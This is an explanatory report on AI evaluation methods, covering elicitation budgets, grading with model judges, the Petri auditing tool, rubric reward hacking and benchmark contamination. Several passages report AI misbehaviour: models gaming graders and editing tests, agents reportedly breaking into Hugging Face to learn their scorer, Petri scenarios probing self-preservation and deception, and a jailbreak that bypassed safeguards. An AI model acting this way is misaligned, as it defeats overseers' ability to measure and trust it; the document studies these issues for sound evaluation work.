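Here g is the estimated number of percentage points that another tenfold increase in tokens would add if the latest rate of improvement continued. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. If an agent scores 40 percent at 5 million tokens and 43 percent at 10 million, g is about 10, so 43 percent is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, g was still above 1 for all ten models at 50 million tokens. A developer can publish this check with its harness so that users can apply it to whatever model they run.

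The token budget can also affect how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of long runs, so the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

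A single long run is affordable, but repeated runs are expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes a joint project between AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 for one model and one prompt. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling produced about the same improvement.

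### Scores that are too high

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to a problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is fair for a task like guessing a password, where a hacker can see whether the guess worked, but not for an open scientific question, where nobody can confirm the answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. Someone who publishes this harness therefore needs to publish the submission rule too.

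A subtler error comes from trying many prompts and reporting the best. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 25 items. The prompts are in fact equally good, and the model has a 50 percent chance of success on any item with any of them. The standard error of each prompt's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25), or 10 percentage points, so some prompts will do better than 50 percent by luck and others worse. The evaluator keeps the luckiest. If *p* is the true success rate, *m* the number of items and *c* the average value of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected best score is approximately

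p + c × √(p(1 − p) / m)

For ten draws *c* is about 1.54, which gives 50 + 15.4, or about 65 percent, a gain of 15 points without any real improvement. With 100 prompts the expected best score would be about 75 percent. Using more items reduces the gain, and ten prompts tried on 400 items would give about 54 percent.

This calculation treats every answer as an independent coin toss, but real items differ in difficulty. A model that always solves the easy ones and never the hard ones will get nearly the same score with every prompt, so in practice luck will usually add less than 15 points. Either way, the remedy is to test the winning prompt on items that were not used to choose it, where its expected score is 50 percent.

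An outsider who knows that the developer tried ten prompts on 25 items can roughly correct for that. If the developer publishes only the winning prompt, the outsider can't tell that a correction is needed.

### Procedures for elicitation

AISI says in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its Science of Evaluations team therefore wrote a checklist that treats elicitation as an experiment. Under the checklist, researchers first establish a baseline so that they can tell whether a new prompt or tool improves on it. They choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against data leakage, in which information from the test items gets into the tuning. They also report failed attempts, because colleagues may otherwise waste time on the same ideas.

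Other parts of the checklist cover prompt and agent design. Researchers look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI describes the more intuitive parts as "evolving norms". This is probably fair, since it is much harder to specify when a researcher has run out of good ideas for prompts than to specify a pilot study.

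In July 2026 a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union went into more detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is guidance for independent evaluators. To deal with the problem of the lucky prompt, the network recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

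- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 percent of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 percent, which the evaluator does not look at during tuning and uses only for the reported score.

With 100 items, the evaluator might explore with 3, tune on 72 and keep 25 for the final evaluation. If the evaluator tested the ten equally good prompts from the example this way, the top scorer would get about 59 percent on the tuning set but average 50 percent on the evaluation set. The final score is unbiased but imprecise, because its standard error with 25 items is 10 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that an evaluator with very many items can use a smaller share for tuning.

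The network also wants evaluators to record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and the reason for their final choice. The settings include temperature, reasoning effort, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model, since hosts can serve the same model with different context lengths or in a compressed version. The guidance formally excludes agent tests, although the network says many of the practices apply to them.

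For the capture-the-flag test with the locked archive, part of such a record might look like this (the entries are invented):

```
change tried                             kept?   reason
1  list the tools before the task        no      no clear gain on tuning set
2  summarise old turns at 130k tokens    yes     agent stopped repeating itself
3  raise step limit from 50 to 200       yes     runs were ending mid-task
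4  tell agent to plan before acting      no      used more tokens, solved no more
```

The network asks evaluators to document how each change affected the results, but a developer may want to keep its model's results private. Leaving out the scores only partly helps. The third line contains no score, but it still suggests that the model can usefully work for more than 50 steps. The developer could instead publish a full record for an open-weight model and keep the record for its own model private.

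METR (2024) had earlier proposed guidelines based on the model's failures. The evaluator improves the agent on a development set, runs it on a separate test set, and sorts the remaining failures into three types. *Spurious* failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, could be removed on almost any task with a small fix. The evaluator may fix these even at the test stage, or count the run as a success. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. The evaluator works on them during development but not during the test. *Tradeoffs* are failures whose fix may help on one task but hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. The evaluator can also fix tradeoffs at the test stage, or try to fix them in development and count any that remain as failures.

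METR's approach gives the evaluator more discretion than the network's does, since an evaluator who may repair failures after seeing the test runs could call an inconvenient failure spurious. METR says a third party should read the transcripts and check how the evaluator classified each failure, which requires that somebody outside the developer can see the logs. METR also lists warning signs, such as a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the evaluator has fitted the agent to particular tasks. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

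### Whether publication makes models more capable

The main objection to publishing elicitation methods is that they also work outside the test. A prompt or tool that raises a score will often make the model more useful to its customers, to rival developers who copy the idea, and to criminals. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as using five to twenty times the training compute. If that is right, publishing good elicitation notes could give away an improvement that would otherwise cost a great deal of money. But the objection applies much more strongly to some kinds of information in those notes than to others.

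Publishing general procedure gives attackers little help. Dividing the items into three sets, running a pilot and recording failures all improve the measurement without making the model more capable. Raising the token limit does make an agent more capable, but anyone with enough money can already try that. An attacker would learn from AISI's curves that longer runs improve results on cyber tasks, but could also discover this by leaving an agent running. Officials who decide on safeguards probably learn more from the curves, because few of them can run the experiments themselves. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Someone who saw only the first figure might approve weaker precautions.

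Settings for a particular model are a harder case, because retained reasoning and compaction make OpenAI's models better at long tasks. OpenAI already recommends both to its paying customers, so an evaluator who repeats the advice adds almost nothing. The settings may also help rivals less than they help OpenAI, which trains its models to work this way. Publishing reveals more if the developer has found a technique it does not yet sell, or if the settings hint at what an unreleased model can do. OpenAI has taken a middle course by giving outside evaluators specific guidance on getting the best from its models and asking them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent. This helps those evaluators avoid reporting misleadingly low scores, but it does not help researchers the company has not chosen.

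Some defenders of publication argue that harness improvements are better made early. If companies spent billions on training models and very little on harnesses, many easy improvements would go unmade. Someone would eventually make them all at once, when models were stronger and people had less time to react. This argument depends on harnesses being neglected, which is hard to believe now that Claude Code and Codex are major products. The same fact also weakens the objection to publishing, since companies already looking for these improvements will find most of them without help. Neither side can measure how much sooner a competitor adopts a technique because someone else published it.

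Another defence is that agents built from prompts and tools work in steps that people can read, so gaining ability this way is safer than training a larger, more opaque model. Critics reply that developers will train the same behaviour into the model, where nobody can follow it. The ARC-AGI-3 results give the critics some support, because ARC Prize can pass the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves back to Astra but cannot read it.

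The objection can be decisive for methods built for a particular task. In an experiment Anthropic describes, language models succeeded on nine of ten simulated networks when they used Incalmo, a toolkit for attacking computer networks. Without it, none of the models completed a multistage attack on any of the networks, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole even one file. These are old models, and AISI's range results show that newer ones need less help. The researchers had also built some of the tools for these particular networks, so an attacker would have had to add others. Even so, publishing such a toolkit would give away much of the ability that the test was meant to detect.

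The danger comes from the task, though, not from how specialised the method is. METR mentions browsing tools that need extra code to read certain websites. Publishing that code would harm nobody, and without it outsiders would have a broken tool and get a low score.

Jailbreaks are the most troublesome elicitation methods to publish because a single one can work on many dangerous requests. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found an attack pattern that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and preserved it across turns. Publishing the attack would have given others a working jailbreak, even though an evaluation without it would have overestimated the safeguards.

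The network asks evaluators to document the jailbreaks they use and their effects. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI safety institute's view that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details such as jailbreaks and hazardous datasets. An evaluator can do both by keeping the full record private and marking in the public harness where it removed the jailbreak. Users would then know that a low score from the public version may reflect the model's refusals more than its ability.

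## Publishing grading methods

Two reasonable graders can disagree about the same output, so an outsider with the tasks, the harness and the elicitation notes may still get a different score than the developer did. Publishing the grader fixes this, but anyone who can score answers automatically can also train a model to get high scores.

### Four ways to grade an answer

| Grader | What to publish | How closely outsiders can reproduce a grade |
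|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Reference answers, the rule for finding the answer in the output, and which submission counts | Exactly |
| Test program | The tests, the environment they run in, package versions and time limits | Almost exactly, if the environment still works |
| People | The rubric, the graders' expertise and training, the number of graders per answer, and how they settle disagreements | Only on average |
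| Model judge | The exact model version and settings, the full grading prompt, the rubric with its weights, and the rule for combining grades | Closely, while the judge model remains available |

Even exact checks involve choices that need documenting. In the capture-the-flag test, one grader might require the submitted string to equal the flag, while another might look for the flag anywhere in the output. A model that printed every string in the archive would pass only with the second grader.

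Graders for software tasks often run tests on the code that the model wrote. OpenAI warns that some tests reject correct code because they check for an implementation detail that the instructions don't specify. Some environments also contain shortcuts, such as a version history that includes the official fix. Outsiders who have the tests and the environment can find both kinds of fault, but they can also misuse the tests, for example by training a model to write code that only returns the expected outputs.

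People can grade answers that no test can check, such as medical advice, but they often disagree. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) relabelled 200 comparisons by hand in *JudgeArena*, which presents an open-source framework that uses models to compare chatbot answers. Human agreement was only 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is partly a matter of taste, so experts who apply a precise rubric should agree more often. An evaluator can let outsiders check how often its graders agree by publishing each grader's marks. If its own results are private, it can publish marks for an open-weight model's answers instead.

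Model judges are much cheaper than people. They also have the most settings to document.

### Reproducing a model judge's grade

Suppose a rubric for a medical question about chest pain has three criteria (invented here). An answer should tell the person to call an ambulance, which has a weight of 5. It should name two warning signs, with a weight of 3. It should not recommend a prescription drug, which has a weight of −2. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such judgments into a score like this:

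score = (weights of good things present + weights of bad things avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

An answer that mentions the ambulance, names only one warning sign and recommends no drug scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 70 percent.

Suppose three judges grade this answer, and two of them wrongly accept one warning sign as enough. If a majority decides each criterion, the answer scores 100 percent. If the answer gets credit only when all three judges give it, the score is 70 percent. The rubric, judges and answer are the same in both cases, so outsiders also need the rule for combining votes. In one study, Mahmoud and colleagues use a majority vote to choose a judge and unanimity for their reference scores, and they state which rule applies where. They also print the grading prompt.

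When a judge compares two answers, the evaluator has to choose how to turn marks into a preference. In *JudgeArena*, the judge gives each answer up to 10 points, and the probability that answer B is better is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (B's points − A's points)))

If B gets 8 points and A gets 6, B receives 65 percent of a win, whereas a simpler rule would give B a full win for scoring higher. Judges can also favour an answer because of its position, so the framework can run each comparison in both orders. It stores these settings and the software versions with every run.

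Even a fully documented grading method can't be reproduced if the judge model is no longer available. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that three well-known benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and m-Arena-Hard, have relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring. A company can also update a model without announcing it or changing its name. An open-weight judge avoids both problems and need not be worse. In Lushtaku and colleagues' test on English instructions, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B agreed with human votes as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash did, with a kappa of 0.17 for each, and cost about half as much.

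Scale AI's *Fortress* has a separate rubric for each prompt. It tests safeguards with 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and a panel of model judges grades the answers. Scale AI has released 500 of the prompts. The general grading prompt for such a test is of little use without the rubrics, but a rubric for a dangerous question might disclose part of the answer. The public half at least lets outsiders see how strict the rubrics are.

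### Petri, a public auditor and judge

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool, built on Inspect, that tests models for behaviour such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. Tests for these behaviours have no reference answers, so a model judge does all the grading.

A run starts with a *seed instruction*, a paragraph that describes a scenario. In one example, a wealth-management firm asks an AI adviser for portfolio recommendations. The adviser can read files showing that an update tomorrow will make it favour risky investments to raise the firm's fees. The run tests whether the adviser will act to protect its current goals. An *auditor* model turns the seed into a conversation with the *target*, the model under test. The auditor plays the user and invents the files and tools. If an approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another.

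The judge then reads the transcript in two stages. It first extracts important moments and quotes the relevant passages. It then writes a summary from those quotations and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. Anthropic says that the judge invents far fewer details when it has to find quotations first. Some dimensions mainly keep the others accurate. Judges sometimes used "misaligned behavior" to flag something odd, against the rubric's instructions, and adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" gave them another way to flag it. Deleting these apparently redundant dimensions could therefore change the scores on the others.

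In Petri's first test, Anthropic ran 14 target models on 111 seeds. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each served as both auditor and judge. Each target went through every seed once with each auditor, which produced 555 transcripts per target. All five judges scored every transcript, for 2,775 sets of scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest overall profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning.

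Anthropic made the tool, tuned the judge's prompt for one of its own models and then ranked another of its models joint first, so readers have reason to look closely at the judges. Anthropic published enough for them to do so:

- When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between the two scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85.
- GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with those judges about other companies' models.
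- OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts, so Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge.

Averaging over five judges reduces these biases but does not remove them. The choice of auditor also matters, because as the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about a tenth of its transcripts.

Anthropic says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the seeds encourage the behaviour being scored. A deception score of 0.2 (the charts convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 1) does not mean that a model deceives people a fifth of the time. Comparisons between models are more informative. This seriously limits a method-only release, since an outsider who runs Petri on one model gets a score that means little until they have run it on others.

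To reproduce a Petri score, an outsider needs the seeds, the text of every dimension, the exact auditor and judge models, the conversation settings and any score threshold. In a separate experiment on models that report wrongdoing by their employer, for example, Anthropic counted only transcripts that the judge scored 9 or 10. Even if an outsider has all of this, the auditor will produce a different conversation in the next run, so outsiders can reproduce the grade of a particular conversation only if someone publishes the transcript.

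The tool has also changed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic had rewritten older seeds to make them more realistic, partly because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Several target models then took less unprompted initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some had probably overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, which now appeared later and among more mundane material. A lower score in the new version may therefore mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity. Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains the tool, lists 38 dimensions in its *Inspect Petri* documentation, and users can write their own.

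### Checking a judge against people

Anthropic advises users to calibrate Petri's judge on a small set of transcripts that they have read themselves. For a judge that gives a pass or a fail, evaluators can do this with a simple count. People grade a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and settle their disagreements, and then the judge grades the same answers. The result might look like this:

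| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers that people pass | 90 | 10 |
| 100 answers that people fail | 15 | 85 |

The judge passes 90% of good answers (its *sensitivity*) and fails 85% of bad answers (its *specificity*).

Suppose the judge then passes 30 percent of 1,000 new answers. The true rate is lower, because the judge lets through some bad answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

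true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1)

= 0.15 / 0.75 = 20 percent

If 200 of the 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 180 of them. It also passes 15 percent of the 800 bad ones, which is 120, for a total of 300. Two-fifths of its passes are wrong, even though it agreed with people on 87.5 percent of the sample. Because bad answers greatly outnumber good ones here, a modest error rate on the bad ones produces many false passes.

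The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks. If *n* is the number of new answers, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the human-graded sample, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. In the example, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 11 to 29 percent. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 30 percent with an interval of 27 to 33, which excludes the true rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 bad answers in the sample. With 150 bad answers and 50 good ones, the same number of human labels would reduce the standard error to 3.8 points. Lee and colleagues describe a way to choose this split after a small pilot.

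The correction works poorly with a weak judge. When sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the calibration become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also shows that a judge's error rates can depend on whose answers it grades. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one biology comparison, a single calibration applied to both models ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence.

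A developer that keeps its results private may want to calibrate the judge on an open-weight model and publish that calibration, which would help outsiders who test similar models. But the same error rates may not hold for the developer's own model, so it should calibrate again on that model's answers. It can publish the resulting sensitivity and specificity without disclosing the score. However, if it picks the answers at random and publishes the number that human graders passed, it has published an estimate of the score. Choosing 100 good and 100 bad answers, as in the table, avoids this.

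### When the grader becomes a training target

Developers can use a public grader to train models as well as evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A published rubric and grading prompt can serve as that grader unchanged. Using an open-weight judge makes a test easy to reproduce, but it also makes training on the test cheap.

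Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using rubrics from an existing dataset as the reward. In some runs, the judge applying the rubrics was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak. In others, it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger models on about 92 percent of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers but played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured how many all three panel models rejected.

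| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The same problem appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, which the researchers had not used in training. The model's score there peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

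In about a third of the more than 53,000 criteria that the judges wrongly credited, the rubric required two things and the answer contained only one. The grading prompt already included an explicit instruction to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so clearer instructions alone may not help much. Splitting such criteria in two before publishing a rubric would probably help more. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a similar approach by repairing faults in a rubric before training starts.

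Training can also invalidate the correction for judge error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + noise

A judge may, for example, favor long answers or answers that claim to be correct. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term. A calibration done before training then no longer applies. Suppose the true pass rate in the earlier example stays at 20 percent, but the model learns to produce wrong answers that the judge passes, and the judge's specificity on the model's answers falls from 0.85 to 0.70. The judge now passes 42 percent of answers. An evaluator who corrects this figure with the old calibration gets 36 percent and wrongly reports a 16-point improvement.

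A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. In the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90 percent of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent to the absence of errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should contain.

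These results come from small models and one training run per configuration, and the reference graders are themselves models that could miss the same errors as the training judge. The rubrics were for individual medical and science questions, so the experiment isn't evidence that any company has trained on a published safety test. But it shows that a model can learn to exploit a rubric without anyone intending it to, which makes a high score on a public grader ambiguous.

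*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This helps a developer that wants to train honestly on a public rubric, but an evaluator can't force developers to use it. Evaluators can also borrow the paper's method of measuring hacking, which grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then tracks the gap between their scores. A gap that widens during training is a sign of hacking, while a training judge that always scores slightly too high produces a constant gap. An evaluator could publish one judge, keep another private, and check whether new models' scores improve under both.

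### Model Risk Bench and training on the test

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a suite that deliberately combines evaluation and training. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it includes shared risk definitions, evaluations, and targeted post-training, which is further training to change how a finished model behaves. NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, and put it on GitHub. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *助力 AI 管控*, describes the intended cycle, in which a company assesses a model's risks, trains the model to reduce them, and evaluates it again to see whether the training worked.

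NVIDIA also lists its NeMo Gym library as a tool for reinforcement-learning environments, evaluation and sandboxing. Developers can use a task and grader written for such a library both to evaluate a model and to train it.

Publishing grading methods can help developers fix the faults that tests find, such as an AI agent obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Most companies that deploy open-weight models have no safety team to design the training data, so a public environment with a working grader could help them a great deal. Alice, a company that supplies adversarial data and training environments, said in an October 2026 press release that the model developer AI21 used its environments to train one of NVIDIA's open models and improved the model's resistance to such attacks by 41 points. Alice built the environments both to train this skill and to measure it.

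If the 41-point gain was measured in the same environments that AI21 trained on, some of it may be specific to them. The model might have learned to distrust instructions in retrieved text, which would protect it from new attacks, or to recognise the style of Alice's attacks, which would not. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the model on new attacks from a different author, but not by rerunning the same test. An independent test would also be more convincing because Alice and AI21 both have products to sell.

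A model can do well on a safety test simply by refusing everything. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which uses the risk definitions from Model Risk Bench, therefore tests legitimate requests alongside harmful ones. This detects models that are too cautious to be useful, but a model that has learned the particular harmful requests in the test would still go undetected.

Whether a developer should publish a grader depends on how people will use the score. If the aim is to help others find and fix faults, training on the grader is part of the benefit, and Model Risk Bench is a sensible design. A developer that uses the score to decide whether a model is safe to release needs a separate grader that was not used in training. It should also disclose whether it trained on the public grader, since outsiders usually cannot find out.

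### Private graders can fail too

Keeping a grader secret prevents direct training on it, but an agent can still look for its weaknesses during the test. The agent works in the environment where the grader will check the result, and it may edit the tests or notice that the grader inspects only one output. An agent that learned to exploit other graders in training can try the same methods on a grader it has never seen.

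METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much grading methods can affect a result. OpenAI reports that the model's raw success rate corresponded to a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking. Counting only the remaining successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

The security company Gray Swan (2026) publishes a separate test of reward hacking. The five models that hacked least, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, still did so between 0.7 and 9.5 percent of the time. These rates depend on the test conditions, so they don't predict how often the same models would cheat on another evaluation.

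Agents may also try hard to learn about a grader they haven't been shown. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Keeping a grader private also hides its faults from people who might report them. An outsider who reads a public test program may notice that it accepts an empty file and report this, so the evaluator can fix it. With a private grader, the model under test may exploit the fault before anyone notices it, and the evaluator will learn of it only by reading the logs.

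A complete grading method therefore includes the human review as well as the automatic grader. Without revealing any scores, the developer can publish who reads the transcripts, how they choose which successes to check, what they treat as a shortcut, and whether a success that used one counts as a failure or is excluded. In the GPT-5.4 case, an outsider with only the automatic grader would have reported about 13 hours.

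## Deciding which tasks and answers to keep private

Unlike a harness, a task may stop being useful once it is published, because models may then be trained on it. This contamination is probably the most common reason for keeping tasks private. Developers also withhold tasks to make tests harder for models to recognise, and because some questions about biology or cyberattacks are dangerous to publish. But outsiders cannot check private tasks or private graders for faults, and recent audits suggest that many tasks are broken.

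### How contamination affects scores

A task posted on the web can end up in a model's training data along with its solution, or an agent can look the solution up during the test. Either makes the model look more skilled than it is on a coding benchmark, and can make it look safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

OpenAI advises evaluators to detect contamination by checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Evaluators can also search the logs for web pages that contain answers, or compare scores on public and private tasks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool built on Inspect, uses separate judges to check multiple-choice benchmarks for contamination, shortcuts and badly written questions.

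Finding a leak doesn't show how much it affected the score. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic says an improved detection method flagged 11 BrowseComp problems that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the problems. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

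### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Each task in SWE-bench comes from a problem that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original report and the old code, and must write its own fix. The fix has to pass tests that the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound. It called this set SWE-bench Verified, and developers began to quote scores on it when releasing models.

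OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing that benchmark too.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public part) |
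|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task, and separately AI agents with a researcher making the final decision |
| Tasks judged broken | 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by the agent review |
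| Broken tasks as a share of the whole set | At least 16% | 34.1% (engineers) or 27.4% (agent review) |

The 59.4 percent figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because its o3 model had not solved them reliably in 64 attempts, so they were more likely than the rest to be flawed. The 16 percent figure is a minimum, since this audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The figures for SWE-bench Pro may also be too low, because reviewers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

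Most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified were in the tests. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation detail, and in another 18.8 percent they checked for behaviour that wasn't included in the description. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the problem but called the function something else would fail.

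These faults helped OpenAI notice the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description had left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the official fix or the wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix down to the line numbers when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected, so readers can't tell how much contamination raised any model's score.

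On SWE-bench Pro, the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete official fix word for word. The scores are still odd, since the best result on the public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27.4 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6 percent. At least 7.7 points of the 80.3 must then come from broken tasks, or at least 14.4 points if the engineers are right. Some of these passes probably came from tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

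The audits support both sides of the argument about publishing tasks. Models had seen the SWE-bench tasks because the tasks and the projects behind them were public. But OpenAI, which didn't write SWE-bench Pro, could find its faults only because Scale AI had published the tasks and tests. SWE-bench Pro also has tasks from private code repositories, and outsiders can't audit those tasks in the same way. If 30 percent of them were broken too, readers couldn't tell from the published scores.

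OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models, preferably in private. This should reduce contamination, but it would also leave the developers to find their own mistakes, which is difficult even with expert review. Three experts checked each task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but at least 82 faulty tasks remained.

### Comparing public tasks with private ones

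Suppose a developer writes 200 capture-the-flag tasks, publishes 100 of them chosen at random and keeps the other 100 private. A year later, a new model solves 45 of the public tasks and 30 of the private ones. The gap is 15 points, and its standard error is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100)

= 0.068, or 6.8 points

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of tasks. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 2 to 28 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the developer still knows very little about its size.

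To blame the gap on contamination, the developer has to assume several things:

- The two sets are equally difficult. A random split makes this true on average, but a developer that published its easier tasks as examples would see a gap without any contamination.
- The private tasks really are private. Running them on a company's hosted model sends them to that company, which is why ARC Prize calls some of its games "semi-private". If the private tasks have leaked as well, the gap will shrink and hide the problem.
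- The tasks are independent of each other. Ten versions of one puzzle provide much less evidence than ten different puzzles.
- The harness, budget and grader are the same for both sets, and neither set has more broken tasks than the other.

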